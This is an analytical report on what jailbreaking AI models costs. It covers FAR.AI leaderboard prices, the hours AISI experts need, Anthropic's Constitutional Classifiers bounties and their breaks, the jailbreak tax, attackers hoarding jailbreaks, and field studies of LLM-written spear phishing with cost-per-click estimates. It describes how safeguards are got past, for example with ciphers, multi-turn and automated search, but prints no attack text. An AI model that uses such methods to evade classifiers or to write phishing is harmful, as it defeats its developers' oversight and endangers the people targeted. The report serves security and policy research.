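Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by average cost, at $24 per universal jailbreak, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The reversal probably comes from the correction for near-duplicates, which grows with the number of jailbreaks that work. Longer answers in cyber can't explain it, because they would raise both prices.

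The researchers' reason for the correction doesn't hold for an attacker who tries candidates in random order, as theirs does. They compare a group of near-duplicates to a single, slightly larger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than many scattered ones. But if 500 of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker will find one after about two tries on average, whether or not the 500 resemble each other. With an overlap of 10%, the formula multiplies those two tries by a *D* of about 51, giving 102. The correction would make more sense in a measure of how easily the company could repair its model, since one patch may stop a whole group of near-duplicates.

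For a random search, the average cost per success is a good estimate of the price of the first success. The search on Grok cost about $3,650 (63 successes at an average of $58 each). With those successes scattered at random through the list, the first should come after about 1/64 of the spending, or $57. The formula's higher prices are more cautious than necessary for anyone who has the list.

### What "more than $14,200" means

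When no candidate works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. The researchers replaced it with a lower bound from the rule of three, a standard way to interpret a run of failures. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, 1,000 random candidates would still all fail about 5% of the time. So if all 1,000 fail, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 combinations work, and that an attacker searching at random needs to test more than 333 on average. Dividing $14,200 by 333 gives about $43 per candidate, or 41 cents for each of 103 attempts.

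The dollar bound is less reliable than the figure of 333 candidates. It is the same for all four models, although their prices differ. On Grok, the random search made at least 40 attempts per candidate for an average of $3.65, so an attempt cost at most 9 cents, not the 41 cents used in the bound. The bound is also the same with and without the screen, which fits the formula only if nearly every candidate passes the screen. If no attack works on a model, nearly every candidate should fail the screen. The attacker would then pay for 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, and the bound would fall to about $1,100.

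FAR.AI's claim that prices vary more than a hundredfold depends on the higher bound. With the lower bound, a jailbreak for either of the two strongest models would cost at least 19 times Grok's $58. The ranking is clear, because the same 1,500 candidates produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the others. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood all 1,500.

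Either bound applies only to random search through combinations of these 67 techniques. If just under 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, 100 million combinations would still include about 300,000 of them. An attack outside the list has since appeared. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that this universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

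### What an expert adds

The red-teamer's 500 candidates did far better than the 1,000 random ones.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Candidates per success, random | Candidates per success, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 56 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | – |

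The expert's list was half as long, so the gain is larger when measured by success rate than by raw count. On Gemini, the share of candidates that worked rose from 1.8% to 46%, about 26-fold. More of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains.

The expert did this mainly by leaving out techniques that rarely help and reusing a few good ones. The expert did not tailor the choices to any model and had to spread them evenly over the 23 core techniques, so a less constrained expert would probably do better still. Expertise made no difference where random search had found nothing that worked. Across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

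Grok's maker fixed one weakness between versions. Expert search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

### What the price leaves out

The test's largest omission is attacks that adapt to the target. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search for every candidate and request would have cost too much. An attacker who wants one jailbreak for one model would not need to run all those searches.

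A model's resistance to fixed attacks can be a poor guide to its resistance to adaptive ones. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single messages with attacks that continue over several turns on 15 models. Single messages succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4, but attacks over several turns succeeded 11% and 25% of the time. The success rate rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1, and fell for three Amazon models. The leaderboard's candidates sometimes include follow-up messages, but these also have fixed wording.

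The price also applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect, rewrite and combine the techniques and build a way to judge the answers. If that took 80 hours at $50 an hour, to use invented numbers, it would cost $4,000, about 70 times the average price of a universal jailbreak for Grok. But the attacker could use the same tools on every later model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that its dollar figures are not market prices, and they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting an attacker's budget.

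The $58 also leaves out the cost of accounts. Finding one universal jailbreak for Grok by random search takes more than 600 attempts, almost all of them openly dangerous requests. Under the earlier hypothetical figures of $10 per account and one ban per hundred failed attempts, the attacker would lose about six accounts, or $60, which would roughly double the total cost.

Errors by the evaluators, on the other hand, probably made the counts too low and the prices too high. The researchers checked 600 answers by hand and found that the evaluators had missed 23.6% of the real successes but had counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. If they missed the same share of every candidate's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score the required 75%. In biology, where they missed a third, even a perfect jailbreak would fall short. The miss rate must vary between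 candidates, since the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but the filter probably still rejected some candidates that should have passed.

Finally, a company could raise the price of jailbreaking its model by making the model refuse nearly everything. FAR.AI's prices would not reveal this, because it tested only harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines whether a model's refusals hold under common adversarial techniques with whether it still answers harmless requests.

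### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may still give wrong answers. The leaderboard's evaluators checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. In the profit condition, less accurate answers lower *G*, the gain from each success, so if a jailbreak ruins the model's answers, the target is almost as well protected as if the model had refused.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss as

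tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

where *B* is the model's normal accuracy and *J* is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the requests it answers. Few people can grade instructions for a weapon, so the researchers made harmless questions forbidden instead. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then broke the ban and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems so that they involved bombs or drug trafficking, which was enough to make it refuse most of them.

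The tax could vary widely between attacks, even those that worked equally often. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school problems, but under PAIR it solved only about 8% of those it answered, a tax of 91%. A plain instruction to ignore the ban did not reduce accuracy, which shows that the ban itself had not damaged the model's ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26%. In one problem, the correct difference between two smugglers' pay was 20 kilograms, but a jailbroken model's reasoning produced 7.

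Larger Llama models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken, which gave some reason to hope that the protection would last. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that among newer models, the more capable ones lost less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences, and used the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort.

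Most of these jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and the stronger models were better at decoding it. This may also explain why the two studies disagree. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that keep the whole question intact, so a capable model can recover it. In the earlier study, the largest losses came from attacks in which GPT-4o mini rewrote the text around the question. The researchers told it to leave the question unchanged, but if it dropped or garbled any details, neither a large nor a small target model could have recovered them.

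Averaged over all the models, the tax was still 12% on questions that mostly require recall and 22% on those that need the most reasoning. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Long tasks may suffer more because errors accumulate. If a task requires ten correct steps and errors are independent, a 7.7% loss at each step leaves 45% of the normal chance of completing it, and a 33.1% loss leaves about 2%.

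But a good attacker can avoid most of the jailbreak tax. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that adapts to the target's filters, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by 2%, and the versions that were best at evading the filters reduced it no more than the others. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. They tested only Claude models and harmless questions, so the tax on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is unknown. The leaderboard's candidates use at most one cipher or similar disguise each, which suggests the tax on those two models is not large.

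A single dollar figure can't capture these differences in quality. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

### The attacker's choice of model

An attacker who only wants an answer can compare models and use the cheapest one that is good enough. By FAR.AI's formula, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 on Grok, $307 on Gemini and far more on the other two models, if they have one at all. If Google made Gemini ten times harder to break, this attacker would still pay $102 for Grok. If SpaceX did the same for Grok, the attacker would switch to Gemini and pay only $307.

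Jailbreaks for models with published weights can cost even less. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had found these models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for its *Security Stress Test* (2026). Attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged, so finding one cost practically nothing. To build the leaderboard, FAR.AI had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro write candidate requests and the sample answers from which the researchers made their checklists.

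How much the most weakly defended model matters depends on what the attacker needs. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do the task, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 add nothing to the search cost. The low price of jailbreaking Grok doesn't help an attacker whose task only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Strong safeguards therefore add to the search cost only for tasks that no poorly defended model can do, and only until one of those models catches up.

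FAR.AI's prices are for models from the summer of 2026, and all four companies' models change quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, but it measures the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Google's model was still easier to break. These rates can't be converted into the price of a universal jailbreak, because the successes may come from many different attacks that each work on only a few requests.

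## Expert hours against the strongest safeguards

FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Skilled people who adapt their attacks to the target get further, and the main resource they use is time. The best records of that time come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, and from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack its safeguards.

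### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model answer dangerous questions about biology. This took ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The first search was short because a suitable attack was already public, whereas the expert had to invent one for the second model.

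AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the time needed varies greatly. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in December 2025 that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes, and others' took about five hours. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, which suggests that strong protection is no longer confined to biology.

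Davies calls time a rough measure. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, who sometimes also have privileged access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the scores from its safety filters so they could see how close each attempt came to succeeding. But expert hours leave out the work done by the experts' software. In a session that The New York Times watched, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax until the testers' program had sent it thousands of questions.

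### Paying outsiders to attack Constitutional Classifiers

AISI attributes part of the improvement to extra layers of protection such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These separate models check the user's messages and the guarded model's answers, and stop an answer partway through if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

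Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find one method of getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A full success would have earned $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, and none of the methods in their 113 reports worked on all ten questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

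The company then held a week-long public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post, reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They received $55,000 in total. Anthropic made the contest easier than a real attack by having an automatic grader tell entrants whether each answer was good enough and by not updating the classifiers during the week.

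*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The first is a version of the original, and the other three check each answer together with its question, which makes disguised answers easier to spot. In the table, a serious break is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak is one that gets answers to all eight. Extra computation is relative to the original design.

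| Design | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Extra computation | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Judges question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The four universal jailbreaks of the original design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one for the second design took 100 hours, according to the people who found them. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found only one serious break, which took 30 hours.

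The final version had the fewest serious breaks per query, but one break is too few to show that it is the strongest. If it were as weak as the original design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none and about a one in three chance of no universal jailbreak. There is better evidence that the three newer designs as a group improve on the original, since they had eight serious breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. That comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

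Automated search, including a method AISI introduced in February 2026, has since broken classifiers of this kind at far lower cost than teams of people. The hours in these tests are therefore upper limits on the time an attacker with the best tools would need.

### Reading the rewards as prices

By Schechter's reasoning, a reward for breaking a safeguard is an upper bound on the cost of breaking it if somebody claims the reward, and a lower bound if nobody does.

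| System | Top reward | Claimed in full? | Bound on the cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, early test | $15,000 | No | At least $15,000 |
| Public contest | $20,000 | Yes | At most $20,000 |
| Original design on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Probably, up to four times | At most $25,000 |
| Final version | $35,000 | No | At least $35,000 |

The third row combines two sources. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original design in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison protected the same model.

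The upper bounds assume that a criminal could run the same kind of contest, which pays only the winners. At an invented wage of $50 an hour, the 3,700 hours that entrants spent on the public contest would be worth $185,000. A criminal who had to hire testers by the hour, without knowing which of them would succeed, might have to spend about that much. A criminal who already knew the right person to hire would pay much less, since even 100 hours at that wage come to $5,000.

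The lower bounds are weaker, as they were for ordinary software. In the first test, people could earn money from partial successes, and they had no reward for getting answers with more than half the detail of an unguarded model's. The weakness is clearer for the third design in the comparison. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, although the top reward was $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The cost of that effort is unknown and may have exceeded $35,000, but the programme had clearly not reached everyone who could break the system.

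### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

The hours needed to break a classifier mean little unless we also know its refusal rate. The prototype that withstood 4,720 hours of attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version for chemical weapons alone. It stopped more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

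The final version from 2026 refuses 0.05% of requests. Its developers compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the reduction came before the new designs. The saving in computation is much larger. If the original design added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the final version adds less than 1%. This is mainly because a first check, which needs very little computation, reads the guarded model's internal activity and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

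An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get refused. Someone asking for a recipe will almost never notice a weapons classifier, but a chemist may. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened the range of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block, which made the model less useful to people who defend networks for a living. It later narrowed the range for biology, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes many fewer blocks on harmless questions as a result.

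### Capability or investment

AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability, measured by its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and its resistance to attacks selected from a public competition. Capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), a correlation of about 0.3. This seems to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues' study of more than 600 pairs of models, which found a correlation above 0.84.

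Most of the conflict arises because the studies varied different things. The correlation of 0.84 is across attackers, while AISI compared targets facing the same set of attacks. Both results can hold if more capable attackers do better against almost every target, while targets differ mainly for reasons other than capability.

The findings still partly disagree, because Panfilov and colleagues also found that more capable targets were harder to break. However, their median curve smooths over differences in safety training between targets and leaves out the four unusually robust Llama models. This reasonably isolates the effect of the capability gap, but it removes much of the variation in defensive effort that AISI's comparison keeps. The correlation in AISI's data would also be weaker if the models in the competition had similar scores.

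The best evidence that investment matters is the model that AISI broke in five hours for biology and in ten minutes for other subjects. Its general capability was the same in both cases, so the thirtyfold difference must come from something specific to biology. Davies attributes it to dedicated work by the company. The subject may also explain part of it, since AISI notes that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block.

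### Ten hours in a months-long project

Critics of these safeguards object that ten hours is very little to someone serious about building a biological weapon. One person working full time for six months puts in about 1,000 hours, so a ten-hour jailbreak would add 1% to the project, and the 100-hour jailbreak in the table would add only 10%.

One reply is that most people who might misuse a model are acting on impulse or have only a vague plan, and may give up after a few refusals. This is plausible, but none of these tests measured how many people give up.

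Another reply is that searching exposes the attacker. Testers of the final classifier made about 114 attempts an hour, so 30 hours would mean roughly 3,400 attempts, most of them about weapons. Under the earlier assumption of $10 accounts and one ban per hundred failures, the attacker would go through about 34 accounts. The $340 expense would not stop anyone, but each new account gives the company another chance to link the attempts to a person and call the police. Anthropic says it could watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and investigate them. Bounty hunters do not face this risk, so their hours understate how hard and risky the same search would be for a criminal.

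A real attacker also has no grader. Contest entrants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, but someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions by following them. A claimed jailbreak may not have produced anything useful. When a researcher said he had jailbroken Fable 5, Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's response that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that disguised text to evade the original classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

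Sharma and colleagues add that making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker who needed such an answer at each of ten independent steps, with a 60% chance each time, would have a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. The researchers' version of this calculation also allows for partial answers, and they present it only as an illustration.

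This last argument is weak against a determined group, which can retry the steps that fail and combine several methods. In the first test, no single report answered all ten questions, but at least four reports answered even the hardest one with half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so together the participants got an answer to every question. Many of those answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to satisfy the grader with long, general text. Still, the absence of a universal jailbreak is less reassuring when attackers have their own jailbreak specialists and need answers to a fixed list of questions.

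So the objection holds for organised groups but is much less convincing for a lone amateur, who lacks the experts' skill and has more to fear from each blocked request. AISI values safeguards for the delay between a dangerous ability first appearing in well-guarded models and becoming easy to obtain everywhere, which gives governments and others time to prepare. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse.

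### Why attackers may save their best methods

The attacks that companies observe may not be the best ones that exist. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that someone who finds a strong jailbreak may do better to keep it for a more capable model. Suppose the chance that it still works halves every *h* months, and its value grows by its present amount every *τ* months, the time in which model capability doubles. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using it today, is

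2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

This is highest at

Δ = *h* / ln 2 − *τ*

or at zero if the result is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as the doubling time. An attacker should then use the jailbreak at once if its half-life is under three months. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is a little over four months and raises the expected value by about 22%. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months, which raises the expected value by 90%.

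Nobody knows the half-life of a secret jailbreak. The essay cites a median of about five years for secret flaws in software, but an AI company can change its classifiers for all users at once and may retrain its model several times a year. The formula also assumes the attacker can use the jailbreak only once, but if using it quietly carries little risk of discovery, the attacker can profit from it now and again later. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

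AISI's testers report what they find, so hoarding does not affect its times. But hoarding weakens any inference from the lack of serious attacks in public, and it raises what a bounty must pay. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year that is worth $20,000 to a criminal today is worth about $38,000 if saved for the best moment. A $35,000 bounty would be too low to buy it, even though the jailbreak could earn only $20,000 now.

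## Spear phishing: the cost of a convincing personal message

The attacks described so far target AI models, but criminals have spent much longer looking for inputs that work on people. The best-measured example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a particular person and uses facts about them to seem genuine. In the early 2010s, Cormac Herley of Microsoft tried to explain why so few people fell victim to such attacks even though most neglected basic precautions.

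### Why most people escape targeted fraud

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that most internet users came to no harm because attacking them would have lost money. About two billion people were online when he wrote, so even two million criminals would each have had a thousand potential victims. The textbook view that a user must block every possible attack, because a determined attacker will try them all, therefore can't hold for everyone.

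In his version of the profit condition, the attacker's costs include two that are easy to overlook: finding a suitable victim and turning access into money. He then divides attacks by how their cost grows. If *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people, an attack is scalable when

*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2 × *C*(*N*)

Ordinary phishing is scalable, since emailing two million people costs little more than emailing one million. In a non-scalable attack, attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable because somebody has to research each recipient. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

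An attacker who pays for each attempt must choose targets carefully. Herley calls a target viable if the person would fall for the attack and the attacker could make enough money from it. Let *d* be the share of people who are viable, and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to make a profit. The attacker can't see who is viable, only outward signs such as a person's job or address. When *d* is small, these signs must satisfy

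*P*(signs | viable) ≥ (*T* / *d*) × *P*(signs | not viable)

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed. *T* / *d* is 0.05 / 0.0001, or 500, so the attacker needs signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. In a population of a million, 100 people are viable. If half of them and one in a thousand of the others show the signs, the attacker has about 1,050 candidates, of whom 50 are viable, which is about the required one in 20.

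Signs this good are rare. Even after decades of development, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without. A criminal also has to find many viable targets before learning which signs they share. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that a targeted attacker needs victims who are visibly much richer than average and so ignores nearly everyone.

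All of this assumes that research and writing are expensive. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to make tailored attacks cheap. They pointed out that even an unreliable model would be useful to a criminal, who would lose only about 10% of the proceeds if the model got 10% of its targets wrong.

### A field experiment with 7,741 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested automated spear phishing as part of regular phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany.

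Their program started with only a list of email addresses. It searched the web for each address and read the first five results. Language models then extracted facts about the recipient, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented people and composed the email. The topics were mostly academic, such as conference invitations. The models were all open, had 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI company could have noticed the campaign.

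The researchers found public information about 4,010 of the employees. The program wrote to 3,310 of them, and a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes researching each person and two writing the email. The remaining 600, along with all the employees about whom the researchers found no public information, received either a generic password-reset message like those in earlier training or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

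Recipients clicked on the link in 3.9% of the generic emails delivered, 10.4% of the automated personal emails delivered and 24.2% of the hand-written personal emails delivered. As a share of emails sent, the click rate for the automated emails was 10.0%.

The paper gives the effect of personalisation as a ratio of 2.74, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, gives 2.4. The 2.74 matches the click rate of all personal emails, including the hand-written ones, divided by that of all generic emails. The 2.4 fits a comparison of the automated emails with the hand-written generic one.

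Both ratios probably overestimate the effect of automated personalisation. People with public information clicked more often on generic emails too, so the fairest comparison includes only those people. The table combines the two generic emails.

| Public information about the recipient | Clicks, automated personal email | Clicks, generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
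| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |
| All with public information | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| None | – | 3.6% | – |

In this comparison, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. Only 32 people in the generic group clicked, so the true factor could be from about 1.3 to 2.5. Some of the difference may also come from the topics, since a conference invitation is more attractive than a password reset.

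Personalisation hardly helped with the people the program had the most information about. Czybik and colleagues looked for a reason in the emails and found that the models paraphrased long profiles more freely and kept slightly fewer of the concrete details, but the differences they measured were small. People with a large public presence may also get more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them, although they were no more likely than others to ignore the generic emails.

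In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about workplace phishing messages written by language models, respondents found the most personalised messages the most convincing, especially those that mentioned a coworker, but vague or incorrect details made them suspicious. The survey asked people whether they would click, which is weaker evidence than observing whether they do.

### The price of a click

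Czybik and colleagues produced 4,010 personal emails in about 50 hours on one graphics card. Renting the card for that long would cost about $100, and web searches add $20, for a total of about $120, or three cents per email. The paper's introduction instead gives a budget of $150, without a breakdown, for the 3,310 people who received the emails, or 4.5 cents per person. At three cents per email and a 10% click rate, each click cost about 30 cents.

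Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that sending also costs attackers one cent per email, because a $1 web domain lasts for about 100 messages before spam filters start to block it. They value labour at either the average US wage of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25. The next table applies these figures to the Braunschweig experiment, with click rates as a share of emails sent.

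| Type of email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.01 | 3.3% | $0.30 |
| Automated personal | $0.04 | 10% | $0.40 |
| Hand-written personal, global average wage | $0.27 | 24% | $1.14 |
| Hand-written personal, US wage | $4.04 | 24% | $17 |

Automation makes a personal email about a hundred times cheaper than one written at US wages, but only about seven times cheaper than one written at $2.25 an hour. Few people earning that wage, however, could match a senior phishing researcher.

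Generic emails still produce the cheapest clicks, so a criminal with unlimited addresses gains little from personalisation unless clicks on personalised emails are worth more. Personalisation helps when addresses are scarce, as they are within one organisation. On the like-for-like comparison, personalising the 3,310 emails produced about 144 extra clicks for $99, or 69 cents per extra click.

Personalisation also helps an attacker who needs only one click to get into an organisation and wants to alert as few people as possible. If recipients behave independently, the attacker needs about 76 generic emails, 29 automated personal ones or 11 hand-written ones for a 95% chance of at least one click. For an attacker targeting one company, the extra cost of writing those 11 by hand is trivial, even at US wages.

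### Why a smaller study found click rates above 50%

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and divided them into four groups. The control group received a lightly adapted spam email, and 12% clicked. The second group received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. An AI agent researched each member of the third group and wrote them a personal email, and 54% clicked. In the fourth group, people checked and sometimes corrected the agent's work, and 56% clicked.

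Each group had about 25 people, so these rates are rough. The 54% for the automated emails is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 71%, but even 35% would be more than three times the rate in Braunschweig.

The emails from Heiding and colleagues were probably better than those from Czybik and colleagues. Heiding's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were among the best models of 2024, with a research agent that kept browsing until it had found enough information. The agent produced an accurate and sufficient profile 88% of the time. It helped that the volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up. Czybik and colleagues used much smaller models and looked at no more than five web pages. In a small trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models did.

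But better writing can't explain the whole gap, because even the expert in Braunschweig who wrote to each person individually got clicks from only 24%. The recipients' expectations must also matter. Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and didn't know that the study was about phishing. The employees in Braunschweig had regular training, and the university had told them a week earlier to expect phishing and delete anything suspicious. Most real targets have neither signed up for such emails nor been trained and warned, so the true rate for a good automated email probably lies between the two results.

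Generic emails do much worse in every study. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 108 older volunteers in California 268 AI-written emails based on templates rather than individual research. Twelve of the emails (4.5%) worked. Each volunteer got up to three emails, and 11% clicked at least once.

Heiding and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that AI now matches human experts. The experts sent the same email about a research project to everyone in their group, while the AI agent tailored each message. A formatting error also turned much of the text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. In Braunschweig, where the expert and the program had the same kind of information about each person, the expert's click rate was more than twice the program's.

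### From clicks to profit

To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues multiplied the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to a payment and by an average payment of $136, then subtracted the costs. Nobody has good data on how many phishing clicks lead to a payment, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6% for real estate, 7.9% for food and drink, and a median of 2.35%. At these rates, a click is worth between 82 cents and $10.74.

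They also allowed $16,120 for building the software, based on 260 hours of a machine-learning engineer's time. The table shows how many people an attacker must email to recover that cost if labour is paid at the global average wage. The last column uses the Braunschweig click rate and keeps everything else the same.

| Share of clicks that pay | Value of a click | Emails to break even, 54% click | Emails to break even, 10% click |
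|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.82 | 45,860 | never |
| 2.35% | $3.20 | 9,878 | about 69,500 |
| 7.9% | $10.74 | 2,832 | about 16,300 |

With the lower click rate and the lowest conversion rate, each email loses about half a cent, so a campaign of any size loses money. This calculation includes the cost of a minute of human time per email. A fully automatic system would avoid that cost and make a small profit on each email even at these rates.

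The paper states that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable but doesn't show the calculation. In its profit table, automated phishing earns $98 an hour at the median conversion rate and the global wage, while human experts earn $1.20, a ratio of about 82. At the highest conversion rate, the ratio is about 36. In the other cases the experts lose money, so there is no meaningful ratio.

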